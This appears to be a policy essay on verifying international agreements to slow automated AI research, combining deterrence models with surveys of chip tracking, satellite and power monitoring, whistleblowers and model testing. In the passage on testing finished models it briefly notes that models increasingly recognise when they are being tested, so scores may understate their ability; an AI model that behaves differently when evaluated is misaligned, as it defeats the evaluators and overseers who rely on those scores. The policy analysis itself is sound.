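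Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power. The rising side can compensate the declining side with a series of concessions if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts quickly, everything the rising side can offer now may be worth less than what the declining side is about to lose. Compounding research could cause this kind of rapid shift.

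A pause can also cause a shift that is hard to see, a point on which Gan contrasts his model with Powell's. The capability gap between the countries stays fixed while both comply, but they keep installing chips, so a later secret programme would advance faster than an earlier one. Each country can therefore become more threatening to the other every month without breaking any promise about research. An agreement that limits research but not the growth of compute leaves part of the commitment problem in place.

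### Violations that leave little trace

Countries harmed by a trade violation usually discover it themselves, because their exporters lose sales and complain. But a secret advance in AI harms nobody until its owner uses it, so until then no other country has a loss to report.

Basic facts about AI research are hard to establish even when no one is hiding a treaty violation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on the share of research spending that companies devote to running AI researchers, one of the numbers needed to judge whether AI progress is self-reinforcing. Estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are also uncertain. Companies could publish these figures without much difficulty, but a state running a secret programme would have a strong reason to falsify them.

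The table compares the four kinds of agreement in broad terms. Individual cases vary, and the entries for AI assume that research gains compound.

| | What one violation can win | Time left to respond | Telling permitted from forbidden | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Protection for an industry, usually reversible | Years; retaliation still hurts when it comes late | Mostly clear, though subsidies cause disputes | Customs records, prices, complaints |
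| Climate | Lower costs at home and a small addition to a global harm | Years or decades | Clear, since a tonne of emissions counts whatever its purpose | Fuel use, industrial output, satellite readings |
| Nuclear arms | Little between large arsenals; much more for a state seeking its first bomb | Months to years | Clear for missiles; harder for enrichment, which also makes reactor fuel | Large plants, special materials, tests |
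| Automated AI R&D | Possibly a permanent lead | Perhaps months | Often unclear | Chips and electricity, both with ordinary uses |

Climate agreements are hard for a different reason. Many countries share the benefit of each emissions cut, so each is tempted to leave the cutting to others, but no country can gain permanent control over its rivals by emitting more. Nuclear arms control is the closest comparison. Its negotiators already had to ask whether they would discover a violation soon enough to respond. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START treaty on strategic weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, the military significance of cheating and the availability of timely countermeasures as separate matters.

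### Would a head start be decisive?

Gan assumes that it would, and his own simulation shows how much depends on that assumption. A follower that begins six months behind and advances in secret throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader. But the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody left to borrow methods from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability. If winning means reaching the final milestone first, this follower's cheating fails even though nobody responds to it until the pause ends. It succeeds only if the follower can turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage before the leader catches up.

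Between more equal rivals, the outcome depends on whether automated research compounds. Cunningham and colleagues call the critical condition self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which in turn produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these three responses multiply to more than 1.

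1. When research effort grows, algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues put this response at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. When algorithms improve, capability rises. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results in one score.
3. When capability rises by one point, AI adds some percentage to research effort. This is the number nobody has measured well.

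The threshold for the unknown number is about 15 per cent per point, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is approximately 1. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Such self-reports are probably too high, which would make the shortfall larger. But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so the most recent points may be worth considerably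 more than the first.

The threshold is uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, but algorithms are improving at the same rate, the first response is below 1. If it were one half, the threshold would double to about 31 per cent.

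Several bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its R&D compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still need chips to test those ideas. Some improvements have low limits. Software that already uses a chip at half its potential, for example, can only double in efficiency. Some better algorithms help only in larger training runs, so their benefits would stall without more compute.

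These limits especially affect a country running a hidden programme, which has to conceal its chips and cannot easily sell its models to pay for more. The more research depends on compute, the less a country can gain from a programme small enough to hide. A country that diverted a large declared stock of chips would avoid some of these limits, but at greater risk of discovery.

Acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A country could then gain a large lead in automated research without a comparable lead in military or economic power. That would make a permanent victory less likely, but a narrow lead could still be dangerous. IFP mentions hacking and persuasion as areas where one developer might gain a significant advantage.

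Measurements of recent progress conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's Mythos models follow a new, steeper trend on the company's own benchmarks, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold speed-up, whereas METR estimated a rough doubling within a year in November. Both could be right if the doubling is too recent to count as sustained. Even a lasting doubling would not prove that gains compound, because a company can also double its progress by hiring more people and buying more chips. Compounding would require the rate to keep rising without those additions.

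The strongest warning came on 28 September 2026 from a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but automation could add the equivalent of millions more because many copies of an AI system can run at once. The group argues that this could compress years of progress into months or less and turn a modest lead into a decisive one. It warns that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. It asks governments to secure agreements to pace progress if needed, and to develop ways of verifying those agreements before they are needed.

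GovAI's summary says preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But the paper itself also accepts that these obstacles, or limits on hardware, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which cites Axios. Adding millions of researchers also increases only one input. By the reasoning of Cunningham and colleagues, this produces lasting acceleration only if the other inputs do not hold it back.

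*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although progress could still be faster than exponential without it. How quickly a secret programme could extend its lead also depends heavily on how long each generation of AI takes to develop. If a new generation needs many months of training and testing before it can help build its successor, the programme has fewer chances to compound its lead before someone discovers it.

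Experts were already split before these results. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, views ranged from rapid acceleration to a mundane extension of existing software tools. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave it 8 per cent. These forecasts predate most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

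The evidence is therefore too weak to say confidently whether a head start would be decisive. The best available estimate puts the feedback below the self-sustaining level, but the estimate is rough, and the quantity it measures appears to be rising.

### If the gains stay modest

Negotiators need not settle the question completely, because later punishment regains its force by degrees. Let w be the probability that an undetected advance wins for good. Suppose that otherwise it comes to light by the next round, and a race follows. Treating the payoffs as averages over all rounds, the cheat receives R with a total weight of

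p + (1 − p)(1 − w)δ,

and compliance still requires this to be at least 0.32. The first term is the deterrent from timely detection and the second is the deterrent from punishment later on.

| Chance that an undetected advance is decisive (w) | Required chance of timely detection, when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 65% | About 0.5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 100% | 32% |

With these payoffs, later punishment alone deters cheating until w reaches almost 65 per cent. This limit assumes that the two governments expect a long relationship. If they expect a shorter one, with δ at 0.5, the limit falls to about 36 per cent.

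At a w of 50 per cent, cheating is against a rival's interests, but a rival that cheated anyway would have an even chance of permanent control if nobody detected it in time. A government that might suffer that loss will want more assurance than the rival's self-interest provides. The calculation shows when a rational rival would comply, and security planners will usually ask for monitoring beyond that point.

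If the gains are modest, the problem is closer to ordinary arms control. A violation would give the cheat a better product or a few months' lead, and the other country could catch up after discovering it. Inspectors would have time to ask about ambiguous evidence, and even a late finding would be useful, because the cheat would lose future cooperation. Regular renewal of the agreement would also help because, as Gan notes, it would give each side more future cooperation to lose.

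However, an agreement signed under those conditions might outlast them. If each new model adds more to research than the one before, monitoring designed for modest gains could become too slow even if no one breaks the rules. The parties could agree in advance to tighten monitoring when the gain per point of capability approaches the threshold, but they would first have to measure that gain. The companies hold most of the data, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence that outsiders could use to estimate the gain.

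## What each party can observe about the other's AI research

A government that suspects its rival of a secret advance has to infer it from what the research uses and produces, such as chips, buildings, electricity, staff, code and finished models. It can see some of these from abroad but needs the rival's cooperation to see the rest.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, start from a system of declarations. Each country would report its large computing facilities and how it uses them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

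- The chips really did the declared work.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other work of any size.
- There are no undeclared data centres.

A well-informed party that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration and a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, that party would build the hidden data centre. Inspectors would then have about a 20 per cent chance of catching the violation, and improving the checks on declarations would not raise that chance.

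### Chips and the buildings that hold them

New chips are the easiest evidence to follow, because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could record each AI chip and follow it through packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips with today's technology. But they consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC would have to admit inspectors too.

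The chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain up to roughly that many chips, and frontier developers were using close to hundreds of thousands in early 2025, so ownership records cannot rule out a secret frontier project. The records also do not show where the chips are. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

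Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. The most distinctive feature of these sites is their cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small and came from a single open-source project, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, smaller facilities do look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

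Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones, and inspectors need the utility's cooperation to get them. Data centres draw steady power day and night, as do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers.

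These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be hard to conceal. At half their nominal speed, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about nine days. Satellite and power monitoring are ready for use, but can only support an agreement about very large facilities. MIRI's draft would require monitoring above 16 H100s, a limit about 600 times smaller than the size of the sites that satellites reliably detect.

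### What declared chips are doing

After locating a data centre, inspectors still have to learn what it does. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six ways to check, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle support all four findings above, so the others could still work if one failed. They designed the layers for work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

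| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they run | Existing features have flaws, and a rival may not trust the manufacturer | Unsolved technical problems; may require new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development; weaker versions could fit existing chips |
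| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations through inconsistent answers | Depends on how well people lie | Could start soon |
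| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other parties cannot easily check the findings | In use |

In rough outline, the sensor layer starts with a company declaring that a cluster spent a month training a certain model and supplying the code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trust and compare the results. A close match is evidence that the training took place as declared, though inspectors need further tests to catch fabricated results. Power readings help show whether the cluster did anything else. If the declared work accounts for only 70 per cent of the computation that the readings imply, the company has to explain the rest.

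The comparison always has a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. One per cent of a 100,000-chip data centre is 1,000 chips, which is not many for training a frontier model but is a lot for testing research ideas.

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the clearest timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report from July 2025. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. For this forecast they chose pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New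 features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock.

One proposed system uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from a piece of data. A commitment does not reveal the data, but the owner can use it later to prove that the data has not changed. A declared data centre would produce commitments for its code, inputs and results as it worked. The owner would later submit the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would check that the data matched the commitments, test it against the rules and release only the verdict.

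The commitments could come from new network hardware or from "confidential computing" features, which already exist in some leading chips and let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Harack and colleagues think the chip-based version could be introduced quickly. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current or next-generation chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. For a treaty between rivals, it is safer to share Baker and colleagues' caution, because the attacker could be a state that owns the chips and controls the building. Harack and colleagues themselves list resistance to very sophisticated attacks as a research priority.

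Little evidence suggests that the serious effort has begun. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still listed verifying chip use among the methods that need significant research and development. If the work began now and took the full five years, it would finish in 2031, three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

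Reliable records of chip use would also be hard to interpret. Patterns of power use may help distinguish training a model from running one, but Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse for rules about particular kinds of development. Inspectors need to see the content of the work to tell an agent that serves customers from one that does research.

### Code, records and people

Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft agreement, looked for ways to check compliance with restrictions on research itself. His catalogue contains 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding covert projects, and twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves because their lawful work resembles restricted research. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of their benefits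 and drawbacks that isn't based on trials. He doesn't specify which research an agreement would restrict, though that definition will affect how well almost every mechanism works.

AI-assisted code review is at the top of his list for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all of an organisation's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a program, so inspectors would not need to read the rest. Many programmers already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws, and developers could adapt some of these tools. It is harder to prove to a foreign government that the review is complete, and that the reviewing system is competent and has not been manipulated. Methods for proving this are not ready, and even a perfect reviewer could check only the code it received.

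Any ambiguity in the rules would also affect an automated reviewer's decisions. The reviewer could plausibly apply a ban on new training algorithms, but to apply a ban on research intended to increase capability, it would have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected laboratories for the body that verifies the agreement. The American nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor can ask why a team started an experiment, notice that a project has no paperwork, and compare what managers say with what staff do. Resident auditing needs no new technology, so a laboratory could admit auditors as soon as its government agreed.

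The nuclear precedent supports stationing inspectors within an industry more than it supports using them between rival countries, since nuclear plants' resident inspectors work in their own country. Reactors also change slowly, whereas AI agents at OpenAI already log about three workdays for each human workday. No small team of auditors could read everything these agents produce. But people still set the research priorities at the leading companies, so auditors could learn a good deal by attending planning meetings and following up on selected projects.

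Scher suggests that laboratories could also register their research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it could also make other evidence easier to interpret. An unexplained experiment on a declared cluster might be innocent. But if the rules require registration and the experiment is not on the register, the laboratory has broken a rule whatever the experiment's purpose, unless the reviewers made a mistake.

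Whistleblowers can reveal undeclared projects. Scher recommends secure, anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. His model for the rewards is an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would add regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which make it harder for an employer to silence people. They would also let employees see some of what their employer has declared, since staff cannot report a false declaration without knowing what it claims.

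The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of n people independently has a probability r of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, 85 of them core contributors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent for all 287, 57 per cent for the core contributors and 10 per cent for a team of ten. The chance would be lower in real programmes, because a state can choose people for their loyalty and watch them closely. Rewards that work for employees of American companies may also have much less effect on someone who would be accusing their own government of breaking a treaty.

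Harack and colleagues think personnel-based methods are too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful alongside technical ones. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the best available ways to find covert projects. These views are compatible because technical methods work mainly on facilities that inspectors already know about, so a hidden project may leave no other evidence until it is very large. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are also among the few methods that governments could use soon.

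### Tests of finished models

If an agreement freezes both computing power and research, AI systems should stop improving. Outside evaluators could test each new model and compare the result with what they would expect from the developer's declared resources. An unexplained gain might mean that the developer had used more computing power than it declared or found a better algorithm through prohibited research. This approach is attractive when inspectors can see little of the development process, because they need access only to the finished model.

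Scher warns that a surprising test score can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation. Researchers still cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether a score reflects their full ability. Evaluators can test only the models they receive, so they would miss a wholly secret project.

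Testing models for unexplained gains is harder when an agreement slows progress without stopping it. Evaluators would have to decide whether a model had improved faster than the agreement permits, and the baseline rate of progress is disputed. Accounts of Anthropic's recent pace, for example, conflict. Evaluators can already test models, but no one has a reliable standard for deciding when a gain is unexplained.

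### Why algorithmic research is the hardest part

A better algorithm can be a short piece of code, and a researcher may need very little hardware to find one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in the initial, large-scale training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper introducing an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total computation used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half needed less hardware than eight H100s. Capping total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half.

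Scher thinks no known method can reliably find a cluster as small as eight H100s. MIRI's draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and satellites can detect only clusters about a thousand times that size or larger. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's estimates rely on published papers, which describe the experiments that worked. Researchers may have used far more computing power on those that failed. The estimates also leave out later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models, as well as the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, some of the innovations may have needed less computing power than the papers report, because researchers with less of it would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett also counts minor and major improvements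 equally, so half of the innovations may not represent half of the progress.

Computing requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed roughly doubled. If this continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s. That would make research easier to notice, but a cluster of that size would still be a tenth as large as those satellites reliably detect. Some of the growth may also reflect the computation researchers had available rather than what they needed.

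*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to think that small experiments are not enough. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without many of the improvements from that period, and found that together these made training less than ten times more efficient. From other studies, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain at small scale was therefore less than 100-fold, under 1 per cent of the earlier estimate.

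They found much of it in changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model. The most important was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which current language models are built. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Next came a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training data. They estimate by extrapolation that these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

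But discovering an idea that works well at large scale does not necessarily require large-scale hardware. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the progress to the transformer, which appears in both studies. Barnett estimates that the team that introduced it in 2017 used hardware less than a tenth as fast as one modern H100, which makes it one of the innovations that took the least computing power to develop. Its inventors could not have learned from such experiments how large its advantage would become at larger scales.

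An influential early rule for dividing computation was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. At that scale it gives similar results to the later rule, but the two diverge in larger models. Scher cites leading practitioners who say that many ideas succeed in small tests and then fail to scale. A hidden laboratory with a few dozen chips could therefore collect promising ideas, but it would have trouble telling which ones would work in a frontier model.

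It would also have trouble using them, since some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to the limit set by the available training compute. Real progress probably falls between this case and one in which algorithms help equally at every scale. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

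Inspectors have a second opportunity to catch secret research when its results are used in a large training run. A project that developed new algorithms on a small hidden cluster would want to train a large model with them, and the largest clusters are likely to be monitored. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for methods that were not known before the agreement. This would not help if the hidden site was large enough to train the final model, or if a country left the agreement and then used its new methods. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to confirm that the code they reviewed was the code that ran, which depends on the unfinished work on chip use.

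### When AI systems do the research

Automation removes many of the people who might report a violation. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence services to watch many of them. As long as research depends on these people, a covert project has to recruit some, and their absence from other work may attract attention. Once AI systems can do the research, the project mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model. It can then run as many copies of the model as its hardware allows, and running a model takes relatively few chips.

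Baker and colleagues expect that organisations would still have leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee the AI systems. But by the formula above, a project that shrank from 287 people to ten would become far less likely to produce a whistleblower, even if each person remained as willing to speak.

Automation could make monitoring easier inside declared laboratories. An AI agent works through written instructions, requests to other software and outputs, all of which a laboratory can log, whereas two human researchers can change a project's direction in an unrecorded conversation. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, though the logs would still contain trade secrets. Many companies already use automated classifiers to detect prohibited uses of their models. Extending these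 to detect AI research would be fairly easy, but it would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover all the work and that neither users nor models are disguising what they do.

AI systems might also act as inspectors or witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor could examine confidential material, design follow-up tests and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human auditor. They also suggest that automated researchers could be trained to refuse prohibited work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but would need the help of people who knew about the violation and might report it themselves. Both ideas require AI systems to be more reliable than they have so far proved to be.

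These advantages apply only to computers that inspectors can monitor. Scher identifies secret data centres as the greatest difficulty in verifying limits on research, and one that grows as AI systems do more of the work. Governments can start recording new chips at the factory before they agree on what research to limit or finish developing the devices to monitor it. Each year they wait adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

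## How much monitoring is needed to deter a secret advance

None of these ways of monitoring would find every hidden programme, but monitoring can deter cheating without doing so. On city transport, for example, inspectors check only a few tickets, and most passengers still pay because the fine is much larger than the fare. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated that if the fare is 3 euros and the fine 60, checking one trip in 20 makes dodging cost as much, on average, as paying. The fines collected are a poor measure of success, since inspectors who deterred everyone would collect nothing. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the city's inspectors recovered only about half of their cost in fines, but that does not by itself show that they were failing.

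Game theorists call such models inspection games, and the American arms control agency commissioned some of the first in the early 1960s. In Avenhaus's version for arms control, a state gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). Officials have often objected that such models treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that complying is in a state's interest without working out what the state would get by cheating.

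Gan's model has the same structure. His payoffs are 2.5 for mutual compliance (C), 3.2 for a successful secret advance (T) and 1.0 for a race (R), so a cheat gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. The highest tolerable chance of escape under Avenhaus's formula is therefore 68 per cent, which matches the 32 per cent chance of timely detection derived earlier. Gan also models the cost of monitoring, the limit on how long inspectors have, and how that time changes during a pause.

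### The agreement game

Gan's game covers a single round of decisions between a leader and a follower, the countries ahead and behind in AI capability.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if one country were cheating.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance. Gan sets the price at 27 times m.
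4. Each country decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
5. If only one country advances, a finding may come to light. Findings are always true, and both countries see them.
6. If the finding arrives within the response window, w, the compliant country can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting gives both countries the race payoff. If it waits, or if no finding arrives in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the compliant country gets 0.6 (S).

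Findings arrive at random but at a steady average rate, so the chance that none arrives in w months is e^(−mw). A country whose rival is complying will therefore comply too if

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear because both countries have already paid it. Solving for m gives the deterrence bound:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

ξ measures how tempting a secret advance is compared with cooperation. With Gan's payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the response window is 12 months, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month. That is a low rate. A cheat would go undiscovered for 31 months on average, and would have a 32 per cent chance of being found within the 12 months that matter. If the window were six months, monitoring would have to work twice as fast.

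Monitoring has an upper limit, the participation bound, because a country signs only if cooperation, after paying for monitoring, is worth at least as much as a race. The total cost of monitoring can therefore be at most C − R = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The minimum of 0.032 costs each country 0.86, more than half of what it gains by cooperating.

An agreement can work only if the deterrence bound is no higher than the participation bound. At Gan's price, this requires a response window of at least 6.9 months. With a shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

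### Deterring a rival and stopping one

At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the usual meaning of deterrence in inspection games. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter when a state expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them. Deterrence in this sense depends on the state judging its chances correctly, so it offers little protection against one that misjudges them.

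Preventing a secret advance from succeeding takes much more monitoring than deterring one. To keep the chance of success to 10 per cent over a 12-month window, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum for deterrence. At Gan's price, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperation. The most monitoring the two countries would be willing to pay for would give them a 49 per cent chance of timely detection.

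Gan's two bounds also omit the victim's payoff, S, although S affects whether a country would respond to a finding. If S is 0.6, a timely warning is worth only 0.4 to the country that receives it. Raising monitoring from the minimum to the maximum would then subtract 0.64 from that country's payoff and add less than 0.07 in protection, even against a rival that was certain to cheat. But a government that feared domination enough to put S at −10 would consider the minimum reckless and the extra monitoring worthwhile if it saw about a one-in-three chance of cheating.

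Monitoring modestly above the minimum also makes cooperation much less fragile. At the minimum of 0.032 findings a month, complying and cheating have the same payoff against a rival that is certain to comply, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. Racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that if each country expects the other to race, both will race, even after signing the agreement and paying the inspectors. At 0.045 findings a month, with a 12-month window for both sides, a country does better by complying if it is at least 52 per cent confident that the other will comply. This monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by about 1.2, to about 1.3, which is still better than a race.

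### How long the response window lasts

Gan measures the window as the time a follower advancing in secret would need to reach the capability at which the leader has paused, minus the time the leader needs to restart. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up ideas that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches the leader.

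If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research. Take a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. These figures imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of its initial progress. By the time the follower has closed half the gap, it is moving 40 per cent more slowly than at the start. Just before it draws level, it is moving at about a fifth of its initial speed. A leader that stops can therefore stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

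The six-month and 12-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the group drafted in about a week in the summer of 2026. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, on the grounds that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, and Gan's figure for the share is inferred from these two estimates and sensitive to both. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies a share of 94 per cent and an eight-month lead implies 58 per cent.

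During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would therefore start with its own research running twice as fast as if it had cheated from day one. Diffusion would be no faster, so the time to catch up would fall by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6.

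| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race pays 1.0, so by month 24 neither country would pay for the monitoring that the other's compliance requires.

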